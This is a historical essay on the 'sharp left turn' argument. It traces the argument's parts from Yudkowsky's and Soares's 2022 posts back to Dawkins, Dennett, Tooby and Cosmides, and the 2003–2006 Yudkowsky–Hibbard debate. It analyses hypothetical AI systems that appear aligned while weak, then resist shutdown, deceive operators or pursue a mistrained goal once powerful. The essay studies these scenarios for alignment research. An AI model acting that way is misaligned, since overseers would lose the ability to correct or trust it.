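# Pre-2020 Roots of the Sharp Left Turn Argument

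## The 2022 argument and its parts

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations covered in its training, and its alignment fails at the same time. Alignment means that the system pursues what its developers intend and accepts their correction. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, introduced the name in June 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had published the central claim earlier that month in a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to cause a catastrophe.

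Soares and Yudkowsky had both written about the subject for years by 2022, and readers differ on how much that year's texts added. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, describes Soares's post as an elaboration of a point Yudkowsky had also mentioned. A later review on the forum LessWrong, *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem*, credits the post with something "new and important". Neither remark establishes what was in print before 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 drew wide attention to large language models (systems that learn to continue text). If the argument was in print by then, it cannot have been a response to the good behaviour of later models.

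Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores the system's outputs, and then run gradient descent, which adjusts the system's internal numbers in small steps to improve the score. Generalization is how the trained system performs in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers call the range of training situations the training distribution, and they call a difference between that range and what the system later encounters a distribution shift. A chess program that has only played from the standard starting position encounters a distribution shift when an opponent shuffles the pieces on the back row, and its skill may or may not carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, and the possibility that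 its skill carries over when its alignment does not.

### Item 21 of Yudkowsky's list

The most compressed version of the argument is item 21 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which begins with beliefs. Suppose an AI predicts that a bridge will carry a certain load, and the bridge collapses. The loss goes up, and gradient descent alters whatever produced the prediction. Because all predictions are tested against the same world, such corrections tend to be consistent with one another. Yudkowsky therefore expects even a simple training process to push systems towards much the same accurate beliefs and methods of forming them.

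Two goals, however, can recommend the same action in every training situation and different actions elsewhere. The loss is then identical for both, so it does not steer gradient descent toward the goal the developers intended. Yudkowsky writes that reality does not "hit back" at a mistaken goal of this kind. He adds that many different goals are stable under reflection, meaning that a system could examine its goal and find no reason to give it up. Greater intelligence would therefore not correct the mistake by itself.

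His evidence comes from biology. Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a process that optimizes for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives. In his terms, natural selection is an outer optimizer because it searches for good systems, as gradient descent does. A human being is an inner optimizer, produced by that search and itself searching for ways to reach goals. Human abilities extended as far as Moon landings, but human goals did not stay close to fitness. Yudkowsky calls the following his central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

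Yudkowsky makes his claim about speed in item 15, not item 21. There he considers fast gains in capability likely and expects many problems to appear at about the same time. In item 22 he gives another reason for the difference between skills and goals. He believes that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machinery works, and that alignment has no similar simple core for gradient descent to find.

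### The OpenMind example

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), makes the same argument through a story about a fictional company. A team called OpenMind trains a variety of AI systems in video games and simulated environments. The systems learn to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. The team trains them to let "operator-designated" characters remove them from a game, a stand-in for accepting shutdown. It also trains them not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, a stand-in for avoiding large side effects. The systems learn to answer moral dilemmas correctly as readily as any other kind of question. The team concludes that alignment was easy.

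In Soares's scenario, one of the systems then takes the sharp left turn. The team had earlier corrected an error in which the system convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely. That correction continues to work after the turn because it made the system's beliefs more accurate. But the training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators when that is useful.

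Soares explains the difference using an attractor well, a hollow into which things slide from many starting points. Many different training tasks reward the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, just as countless sums about bags of apples follow the same few laws of arithmetic. A system under enough training pressure therefore slides towards general competence. The well does not determine what the system uses that competence for, which Soares calls a "free parameter".

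Soares considers this problem "upstream" of two others: directing an AGI at a chosen objective and making it corrigible, or willing to accept correction and shutdown. Yudkowsky had long illustrated both with a puzzle in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great capability. If the AI copies strawberries rather than doing something else, its makers have succeeded in directing it. If it then stops, it is corrigible (or shares human values very closely). Soares thinks a solution that worked before the turn would by default fail after it.

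An objection to the story is that training supplies information about goals as well as skills. Soares (2022) attributes this objection to an imaginary version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar in a follow-up post of 12 July, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The imaginary Hebbar argues that each step of gradient descent moves the system a little towards both competence and what the developers value, so long enough training on a perfect objective should deliver both. Soares replies that he expects many of the gains to come from sources other than training. Much of what humans can now do is stored in their culture and textbooks, not their genomes, and an AI could likewise pick up abilities that gradient descent did not shape. The objection stands if most of an AI's gains instead come through training on a good objective.

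### Seven parts

The two texts, taken together, contain seven claims that a reader can look for separately in older writing.

1. *Capabilities leap far beyond training.* Soares expects that some team will eventually have an AI that "starts generalizing sufficiently well, sufficiently far outside of its training distribution" to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He does not think its most skilled feats will need training of their own, just as human brains needed no generations of selection for rocket engineering. There are two ideas in this part, how far the abilities reach and how quickly they arrive, and an author can hold one without the other.

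2. *The leap does not need recursive self-improvement.* Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at improving its design again. "I'm not talking about recursive self-improvement," Soares writes in a note. He allows that it is one way to take the turn, but he points out that humans outstrip the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Yudkowsky has no equivalent sentence in item 21, although nothing in that item depends on self-improvement. MIRI's writers had the topic in view that summer: Bensinger (2022), in *July 2022 newsletter*, summarises both texts and also points readers to a separate discussion by Soares of what MIRI had written about recursive self-improvement in the past.

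3. *Earlier good behaviour fails in the same step.* When capabilities leap, Soares writes, the AI's "alignment properties are revealed to be shallow". The verb matters. On this account the system never had the goal its developers saw in its behaviour, and the new situation exposes the fact. Yudkowsky's version in item 15 is that a fast gain may break many of the conditions on which alignment depended, all at once. A slow drift of a system's values over many years would be a different claim.

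4. *Training pulls beliefs towards one right answer but has no such pull on goals.* "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into," Soares writes. This is the matter of Yudkowsky's item 21, and it is the part that explains why skill and alignment should come apart in one direction and not the other. A general warning that machines may end up with the wrong goals does not contain it.

5. *The incentive to survive and keep control overrides trained restraints.* Soares expects shutdown training to lose out to "the convergent instrumental incentive to survive the day". The phrase refers to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as survival and resources. Yudkowsky compares corrigibility training to teaching a system sound arithmetic and then demanding that, as a special case, 222 + 222 should equal 555. The exception might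 hold on familiar problems, and he expects it to break on new ones.

6. *Human evolution is the precedent.* Soares calls it "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". He uses it for two purposes. Humans invented condoms and went on enjoying food for its own sake, even once they could understand fitness, and this supports the claim about goals. Humans also caused a sharp bend in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, which other animals had improved only gradually, and this supports the claim about a leap. Readers questioned the comparison from the first comments onwards.

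7. *Good behaviour before the leap is weak evidence.* Soares expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the turn and thinks this will "build a false sense of security". His illustration is that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, which is no reason to think that a more intelligent chimpanzee would remove its own hunger drive in order to eat purely for the sake of fitness. He also answers in advance the charge that this makes his view unfalsifiable.

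Of the seven claims, parts 1 and 3 describe the event itself, parts 4 and 5 give its causes, and part 6 gives evidence. Parts 2 and 7 mainly address objections. Part 2 addresses the doubt that an AI will rewrite itself, and part 7 addresses the observation that existing systems behave well. A writer could add or drop either part without changing the predicted event, so these two deserve particular attention from anyone checking whether the argument was adjusted later.

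Parts 4 and 5 both explain why alignment fails, but part 4 is only the claim that nothing draws an AI's goals to the right place, whereas part 5 adds a force that acts against the restraints. An early commenter on Soares's post in effect asked about this difference. The commenter granted that accurate thinking has a common structure and that the coherent pursuit of goals (including the avoidance of shutdown) has another, and asked why an AI would not learn something close to the first well before it learns the second. If it did, there could be a period in which AI systems were scientifically brilliant and still accepted shutdown. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to believe that the two structures are basically the same.

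### A check against another division

Someone who divides an argument to trace its origins can unintentionally choose parts that match the earlier sources. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, and colleagues divided the sharp left turn argument for a different reason, to make it more concrete. Their *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, whose first instalment LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page dates to 12 August 2022, identifies three main claims and lists supporting arguments for each, with references to Yudkowsky's numbered items.

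| Part | Yudkowsky's items | Place in the version by Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leap beyond training | 11, 15, 21, 22 | Claim 1, capabilities generalize far; simultaneous and sudden gains are optional additions |
| 2. No self-improvement needed | No direct statement | No separate claim |
| 3. Good behaviour fails in the same step | 12, 15 | Claim 2, alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition |
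| 4. A pull on beliefs, none on goals | 21, 22 | Argument for Claims 1 and 2 |
| 5. Survival overrides restraints | 23, 24 | Argument for Claim 2 |
| 6. Human evolution | 15, 16, 21, 22 | Comparison that explains how Claim 1 could come about |
| 7. Weak evidence from good behaviour | 12, 13, 17, 31 | No separate claim |
| Not among the seven | 4 | Claim 3, humans cannot intervene to prevent or align the transition |

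The two divisions share the same core. They differ most in Claim 3, which has no counterpart among the seven parts. Krakovna and colleagues need it because they are describing a threat, and there might be no disaster if people noticed the turn and had time to correct the system. Claim 3 is about human institutions and reaction times, and the truth of item 21 doesn't depend on it. But older writers who expected a sudden jump in AI capability often concluded that nobody would be able to react, and a comparison limited to the seven parts will miss that conclusion.

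Krakovna and colleagues also treat suddenness as optional, since capabilities could generalize far by gradual steps and the other claims might still hold. One of them later added that a broader account of AI risk, which they regard as closer to a consensus, includes Claims 1 and 3 but does not require simultaneous or sudden gains, or the strong form of Claim 2. On that reading, the sharp left turn differs from other warnings by combining the speed in part 1 with the failure in part 3, and an older text that lacks both is at most distantly related to it.

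A reader can divide the argument correctly and still miss how it works. *Sharp Left Turn: a more important problem* complains that many readers of Soares took him to be reporting a gap between skill and alignment and overlooked the mechanism. In the review's own version, a neural network early in training may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. Gradient descent favours a more coherent agent because it performs better, but that agent stores its goal differently from the loose collection, so nothing carries the old goal over. This change happens inside training, whereas Soares in July expected many of the gains to come from outside it. The two predictions are compatible but different, and a remark in an older text that some machine's skill outran its purpose would establish neither.

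The number of parts the argument is divided into can affect how original it looks. Small claims are easy to find separately but hard to find in one text, so dividing the argument into seven makes it more likely to look like a new combination of old ideas. Dividing it into three broad claims makes it easier to find one older text that seems to contain them all. A conclusion that holds under both divisions is therefore more reliable than one that holds only under the longer list.

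### Three verdicts and what would support them

The 2022 argument is a *restatement* if it repeats an argument from older texts. The best evidence would be a text from before 2020 that contains most of the seven parts and uses them to reach the same conclusion. The older text need not use the same wording or Soares's name for the event, but its reasoning must match. Part 4 is especially important, because without it the older text doesn't explain why alignment would fail where skill succeeds.

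*Recombination* means that the 2022 argument is the first to join older claims. The evidence is that each part appears somewhere before 2020 and that a search finds no older text connecting them. The second finding depends on how thorough the search was, and one overlooked essay could change this verdict to the first.

*After-the-fact adaptation* means that someone added or changed a claim to accommodate an earlier observation. This is the hardest to show because it depends on the order of events. It requires a dated observation (such as a language model answering moral questions well), an earlier version of the argument that predicted something else or left the matter open, and a later version in which the claim is new or different. The case is strong if the earlier version plainly predicted the opposite, but weak if it was silent, because authors leave out much of what they believe. A claim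 published before the observation is not an adaptation, however well it fits.

Some parts of the argument may be older than others. If the account of beliefs and goals in part 4 is old but part 7 is a later addition, for example, a single label for the whole argument would be misleading.

### Examples, dates and versions

A familiar example in an older text can mislead, because the same example can support several conclusions, as it does in Yudkowsky's own list. Item 16 uses the human departure from genetic fitness to argue that training on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system, which would be true even if human abilities had grown slowly. Item 15 uses the same history to make a point about timing. Yudkowsky places the start of farming about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and says that behaviour had still not broken with fitness by then;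 the break came later, in a short burst of technology that included contraception. Item 21 uses the example to illustrate the difference between beliefs and goals. An author who mentioned contraception in an earlier decade might have been making any of these points, or a different one, such as a claim about human psychology unrelated to machines. The example alone shows that part 6 had a source, but only the conclusion drawn from it can show whether the author had reached the 2022 argument.

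A publication date gives only the latest time at which an idea could have arisen. Yudkowsky opens his list by saying that he had failed several times to write it up in good order, and Soares says that Yudkowsky had been pointing at the strawberry problem "for quite some time". Some of the material was therefore probably old by 2022, but these remarks are recollections and cannot substitute for a document with an earlier date.

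Even recent dates need checking. Bensinger's newsletter presents both texts in its issue of 30 July 2022, so a reader could assume that Soares's post dates from July. LessWrong's index dates it to 15 June; the follow-up came out in July. An error of a few weeks makes no difference to a comparison with the 1990s, but it could reverse the order of a claim and an observation from the same season, and a charge of adaptation depends on that order.

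Forum posts can also change after publication. The LessWrong version of the 15 June post links to a post published on 12 July. The link is labeled "edit", and the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum has only the original promise of an upcoming post. This change is harmless, but an author can also revise a sentence without labeling the edit, and then only an archived copy or the site's revision history will show what readers first saw. LessWrong's one-sentence definition of the sharp left turn heads a list of posts that begins in June 2022, but the page was last edited in December 2024, so the definition alone does not show what Soares meant when he introduced the term.

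## 1976 to 2007: Evolution, contraception and the origin of human values

Part 6 of the 2022 argument relies on a story already familiar in biology. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people now use contraception. Writers who told versions of this story before 2008 drew conclusions about free will, the meaning of thoughts, the methods of psychology and the content of human values. Conclusions about what training would do to an AI are much harder to find in their work.

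### Survival machines

Richard Dawkins, a zoologist, gave the story its best-known early form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He described animals as survival machines that genes build to carry themselves into the next generation. Genes act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment, so they influence how its brain develops, and the brain makes the decisions. Genes can do this efficiently by giving the brain a list of rewards, such as a sweet taste or orgasm, and leaving the animal to learn how to obtain them. Dawkins observed that such a list amounts to a prediction that eating sugar and copulating will help the genes survive. The prediction does not account for saccharin, masturbation, or the dangers of sugar where there is too much of it. He also imagined an extreme that no species had reached, in which the genes would give the brain a single instruction to do whatever it judged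 best for their survival.

Most of the mechanism was therefore in print 31 years before Yudkowsky wrote about it. Dawkins used it to defend human freedom, and he ended the main argument of the 1976 edition by claiming that humans, alone on Earth, can rebel against their genes. When critics accused him of genetic determinism, he replied in a note to the 1989 edition that human brains are independent enough to rebel, and that people do so in a small way whenever they use contraception. Readers may misremember that remark as part of the original book. Dawkins welcomed this rebellion, whereas in the 2022 argument people are in the position of the genes, and a rebellion by the AI they have built is a catastrophe.

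The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined the survival machine as an actual robot in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", an essay he circulated in draft in 1986 and published in 1987. He asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century, which is possible only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The reader can't count on distant descendants to look after the capsule, and a fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a road through the site. The better plan is to build a mobile robot that carries the capsule, finds energy, avoids danger and bargains with other robots on similar missions. Since the owner is unconscious throughout, the robot has to make its own plans.

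In Dennett's version, the robot's ultimate goal is to preserve its owner, and it works out subsidiary goals from that one. He allows that it might act against the owner's purposes, even suicidally, and suggests this could happen if another robot persuaded it to serve some other mission. Nothing in the robot's construction replaces the owner's goal with a substitute that merely worked well during testing, though later readers can easily mistake this for a story about a machine that acquires the wrong goal.

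Dennett was writing about intentionality, the property that thoughts and words have of being about something. Several philosophers, among them John Searle and Jerry Fodor, held that human thoughts have this property in their own right, while a machine's states only derive it from the people who made the machine. Dennett replied that humans are related to their genes as the robot is to its owner, so if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too. He accepted in passing that our interests "as we conceive them" may diverge from those of our genes. *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994) still described the essay as a sketch of a theory of where intentionality comes from.

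Dennett argued from an imaginary machine to human beings, whereas the 2022 argument goes from human beings to future machines. He also pointed out that the robot's engineer has consciousness and foresight, while natural selection has neither. Twenty years later, Yudkowsky made that difference the centre of his explanation.

### Adaptation-executers

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) provided the vocabulary that Yudkowsky later borrowed. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection produced. Their best-known sentence, as quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Tooby and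 Cosmides reasoned that natural selection cannot adjust an organism's behaviour to suit a particular situation, so the organism can only run the adaptations it inherited, whether or not they still help it reproduce.

Tooby and Cosmides wanted to change how psychologists worked. They treated psychology as reverse engineering, in which researchers have working examples of a design and need to find out what each component does. Many social scientists accepted that selection had built intricate organs but doubted that it had built intricate minds. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the eye, the standard example of good biological design, is already a psychological example, because it exists to process information and does nothing mechanical or chemical for the body. They used AI to show how difficult seeing is, since attempts to give computers vision had revealed how much machinery it requires.

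Tooby and Cosmides considered evolution's products better organized, in most cases, than anything human engineers had managed to build. They also granted that selection may miss a solution any engineer would notice, and they compared an evolving lineage to a ship that can never enter dry dock and must be repaired plank by plank at sea. Yudkowsky kept their sentence about organisms but dropped much of their admiration for evolution as a designer.

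### Yudkowsky's posts of November 2007

The three relevant posts appeared within two weeks on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose archive of Yudkowsky's writing later moved to LessWrong. The first, "Evolutions Are Stupid", appeared on 3 November. GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists "Thou Art Godshatter" under 13 November.

The first post is about the speed of evolution. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of *N* the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 has a 6% chance of spreading through the population and, when it does, takes an average of 768 generations. *Stupidity of Evolution*, by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, later summarized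 the wider claim that evolution can reach only a small region of the possible designs and searches that region very slowly. In a companion post, *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky drew the lesson that human designers should not imitate evolution. He compared a human who did so to a sophisticated modern bacterium taking chemistry lessons from the first molecule that copied itself.

"Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" applies the borrowed sentence to food. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and ancestors who sought them out left more descendants. Selection produced a sensor on the tongue, connected to circuitry that makes a person want more of whatever they have just eaten. The sensor contains no information about reproduction. Calories later became plentiful in rich countries, and manufacturers began to sell ice cream, which holds more sugar, fat and salt than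 any food those ancestors could find. The taste buds stayed the same because overeating is too recent for selection to have altered them. People therefore still want chocolate, make plans to get it, put on weight and, according to Yudkowsky, get fewer dates and have fewer children.

In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor add a way to test this account. If taste buds pursued fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, but their tastes do not change in this way.

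Yudkowsky concludes in the post that the history of selection explains the taste bud but does not determine what eating chocolate should mean to the person who eats it, which he leaves to that person's moral philosophy. He compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, which somebody designed to turn screws but a murderer can use as a weapon. The designer's intention explains why the screwdriver exists, but that intention is not in the metal itself.

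One commenter thought the contrast in the title was false. He argued that fitness explains *why* an organism behaves as it does and adaptations explain *how*, so the same organism can be both an executer and a maximizer. He compared organisms with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, which executes instructions but also maximizes the expected value of its position, and can still lose when its estimates are wrong. On this view, a person who overeats would be pursuing fitness using outdated estimates. Other commenters objected that such a broad description fits anything an evolved creature might do, including suicide.

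This exchange bears on part 6. If the commenter was right, people evolved to want fitness but hold some mistaken beliefs, and better information should correct their behaviour. If he was wrong, people have other goals, and information will not make them want fitness. The taste bud example cannot settle the question, because taste buds cannot learn that ice cream is unhealthy. A person can learn about natural selection, and Yudkowsky considers this case in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007).

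He begins there by asking why evolution did not create beings who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Such beings would eat because they had concluded that they needed food to reproduce, and they would have no interest in condoms. The commenter had quoted Tooby and Cosmides as doubting that any computational system could have a goal like "maximize your fitness". But Yudkowsky thinks a pure fitness-maximizer is possible in principle, and he looks for historical reasons why none appeared.

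Humans value things other than reproductive fitness mainly because of the order in which abilities evolved. For millions of years, animals could not reason about distant consequences, such as fatty food in autumn leading to offspring the following summer. Selection instead produced brains that rewarded things close at hand that tended to go with reproduction, such as food, sex, status and the company of allies. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's single criterion "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When human ancestors became able to plan across many domains, they used the ability to pursue what their brains already rewarded. Replacing those rewards with an explicit goal of fitness would have required a complete redesign, which evolution cannot carry out in one step.

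People who learn about fitness do not reorganize their lives around it. Yudkowsky gives their reaction as "Where's the fun in that?" This is evidence against the commenter's view, because someone with the right goal and faulty information would have welcomed the correction. It also anticipates a claim in item 21 of the 2022 list, that an intelligent system can examine its goal and see no reason to give it up.

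### Applications to AI before 2008

"Thou Art Godshatter" explains why humans value so many things. It makes no forecast about AI, and two of its passages would be an awkward basis for the 2022 forecast.

In the first passage, Yudkowsky imagines a human engineer in evolution's place who has just invented a creature capable of planning. The engineer would convert the old rewards into explicit knowledge about fitness and leave the rest to reasoning, and the result would lack "the obvious failure mode where it invents condoms". Yudkowsky says evolution produced that failure "above all, because evolution is stupid in an absolute sense", and adds that the first brains were not general enough to hold anything better than short-term desires. A reader in 2007 could reasonably have concluded that competent designers would avoid the problem.

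In the second passage, Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of natural selection might produce true fitness-maximizers, if intelligent beings were foolish enough to let it continue. He cites *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle in which an intelligent species has evolved far in that direction. In 2022, Soares had his imaginary Vivek Hebbar raise a similar objection, that enough training on a perfect objective would eventually instil it. The 2007 remark is speculative and conditional, but it treats the gap between selection and human goals as something that more selection could close. This is in tension with part 4, where training has no pull on goals comparable to its pull on beliefs.

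Yudkowsky was thinking about AI when he wrote these posts, and within a month he used them to support a warning about it. In "Fake Utility Functions" (December 2007), he responded to people who believed they had found one simple goal that would make a superintelligent AI safe if somebody programmed it in. He argued that evolution left humans with complicated values that will not fit into such a formula. The danger in this warning is that programmers will write down the wrong goal and the AI will faithfully pursue it, whereas in the 2022 argument the system ends up with a goal that nobody wrote.

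Yudkowsky comes closer in an earlier text, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter that he had drafted by 2006 and published in 2008. He discusses evolutionary programming, which produces software by random variation and selection, and warns that it does not precisely preserve the programmer's target. The resulting code usually does what the programmer asked under the test conditions, but it may also do something else. This is a forecast about the products of an automated search, so at least one such forecast was made before 2008. However, Yudkowsky bases it on the technique's randomness, and the passage does not mention contraception or human desires. It also does not say that the software's abilities would carry over to new conditions while its target would not.

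Dennett's essay contains a less direct example. He reports that the philosopher Fred Dretske, on hearing about the hibernation robot, replied that its states could acquire meanings of their own after a period of learning, but that its engineers could not supply such meanings at the outset. Dretske thus held in the 1980s that learning could give a machine something its makers had not put there. He was discussing what the machine's internal states represent, not whether it would keep serving its owner.

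These cases qualify the distinction between using evolution to explain human values and using it to forecast an AI's goals, but the distinction still holds. Before 2008, writers used the contraception example to explain human values. Yudkowsky made limited use of evolution to forecast an AI's goals in his warning about automated search, but he did not use the contraception example there.

### The missing inference

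In 2022, Soares used human evolution to support two claims, one about goals and one about a leap in ability. The 2007 posts contain almost all the biology for the first claim. They describe a process that selects on a single criterion and produces creatures that plan for other ends and keep those ends after learning what the criterion was. In the vocabulary of 2022, "Thou Art Godshatter" describes an outer optimizer producing an inner one. The posts offer very little support for the second claim, though Yudkowsky does contrast the speed of human design with the slowness of evolution. His argument that AI could make a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human ability is in other texts, including the chapter he had drafted by 2006.

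The posts do not explain why the developers of an AI would be in evolution's position. The engineer in Yudkowsky's 2007 posts understands the creature and can rewrite its motives directly. Developers who train a system by gradient descent do not write its motives themselves, so they may have no more access to them than natural selection had to ours. Getting from the 2007 posts to the 2022 argument therefore requires the further premise that training resembles natural selection in the respects that made human goals diverge from fitness. Without that premise, a reader can accept all of "Thou Art Godshatter" and still expect a well-designed AI to want what its designers intended. Researchers worked out natural selection as a model of machine learning in the decade after the posts.

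## 2001 to 2014: AI that behaves well only while it is weak

Yudkowsky's most detailed early forecast about a trained AI came from a long disagreement with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, rather than from biology. They disagreed over whether an AI could learn to value human happiness from examples. Yudkowsky predicted that Hibbard's AI would behave well while it was weak and cause a catastrophe once it was strong. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar reversal and named it the treacherous turn.

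### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected controlling robots with laws like those in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He argued that laws are ambiguous, and he did not want a super-intelligent machine searching for loopholes in the laws governing it. He preferred to shape the machine's goals, taking as his model reinforcement learning, in which a system tries behaviours and learns to repeat those that bring a reward.

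Under his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" the result into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness acted as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would value the happiness they predicted.

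Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so his model was a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any interests of its own. He did not discuss whether the recognizer would still pick out the right things after the machine became far more powerful than its trainers.

Yudkowsky raised that question in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his message of 29 May. Yudkowsky wrote that either a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins could satisfy a machine trained on human expressions of happiness. The machine would "appear to work" as long as it was physically unable to replace people with mannequins, or as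 long as it "calculates it cannot win such a battle once begun".

Hibbard replied the next day that he expected any truly intelligent AI to develop as a child does. A baby loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, those simple values become attached to a rich understanding of her. In the same way, an AI would come to associate human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. It would not use mannequins, just as he would not replace his wife with a doll and a tape recording. Hibbard assumed that an AI's values would improve along with its knowledge, and the two men argued about that assumption again three years later.

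### The 2006 chapter

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, asked several mailing lists for corrections to two book chapters. One was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which contains his warning about evolutionary programming. In a draft dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguishes two ways to fail at building a safe AI. In a philosophical failure, the programmers aim at the wrong thing, for example by building in a political system that they wrongly believe will make people happy. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmers think it does. He illustrates technical failure with Hibbard's proposal.

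He introduced the problem with a story about the US Army that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing on the other half of the photos had not revealed the problem because those photos had the same flaw.

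Yudkowsky expected the same thing to happen to Hibbard's AI on a larger scale. During development, the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code without its consent. Later they can no longer change it, so they must rely on the goals they have already given it. The AI's situation also changes. A weak AI can make people smile only by doing the tasks they set it. A superhuman AI with its own molecular factories might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, if its recognizer puts those in the same category as smiling people. Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI "appears to work fine during development" and becomes catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers. In a footnote, he calls this form of failure especially dangerous for that reason.

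The August draft differs from the one Yudkowsky circulated in June, since another of its footnotes mentions Hibbard's response. Hibbard quoted the question about smiley faces on 5 June, so it was already in the June version. The prediction of early good behaviour goes back at least to the 2003 email. Oxford University Press published *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2008, in a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

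### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley face for a smile?

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, complained that he had never proposed to use a network like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build systems that recognize human expressions more accurately than humans do, and that such a system will "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures of smiley faces. He later put the objection more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), accusing Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI is both intelligent enough to control the galaxy and too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique of such arguments, describes this view as probably the majority opinion among lay people.

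Hibbard was asking why an AI's abilities should succeed where its values fail, the question that part 4 of the 2022 argument answers. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 6 June under the same subject line. Hibbard seemed to imagine a superintelligence that would inspect its own goals, notice that its makers had meant something else, and correct the goals. Yudkowsky objected that "The AI *is* the code," so nobody hands it the code to look over.

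He then explained why training would not have corrected the mistake earlier. In his account, an AI in its "youth" cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never see it do so and never teach it that such things are not smiles. By the time it can, their disapproval comes too late, because a vast number of smiley faces outweighs their "frantic frowns".

The next day Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he expected reinforcement learning to fail at intelligence or at friendliness, meaning safe and benevolent goals. If the problem was friendliness, he wanted Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger design, and suggested one in which the AI recognizes people and their emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, and gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. He had also given up on hard-wired recognition. In a 2004 paper he described two processes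 that keep learning. One learns to recognize happiness, with human agreement as its reward, and the other learns how to act, with recognized happiness as its reward.

On 12 June Yudkowsky (2006) said that he was talking about friendliness and separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling two pictures apart requires only the information in the pictures, so a computer can do it by checking whether their pixels are identical. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley face from a person. But classifying the pictures as good or bad examples also requires knowing what the person sorting them has in mind.

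He reversed the tank story to show this. In his version, the researchers wanted to detect cloudy days, used the same photos and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, and discovered that the network was detecting tanks. Nothing in the photos determines which of the two networks made a mistake. He argued that more computing power would not help, since a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same examples.

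Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June that people agree on most classifications, which is how they understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn the classifications people share if it is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications. In his view, people very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

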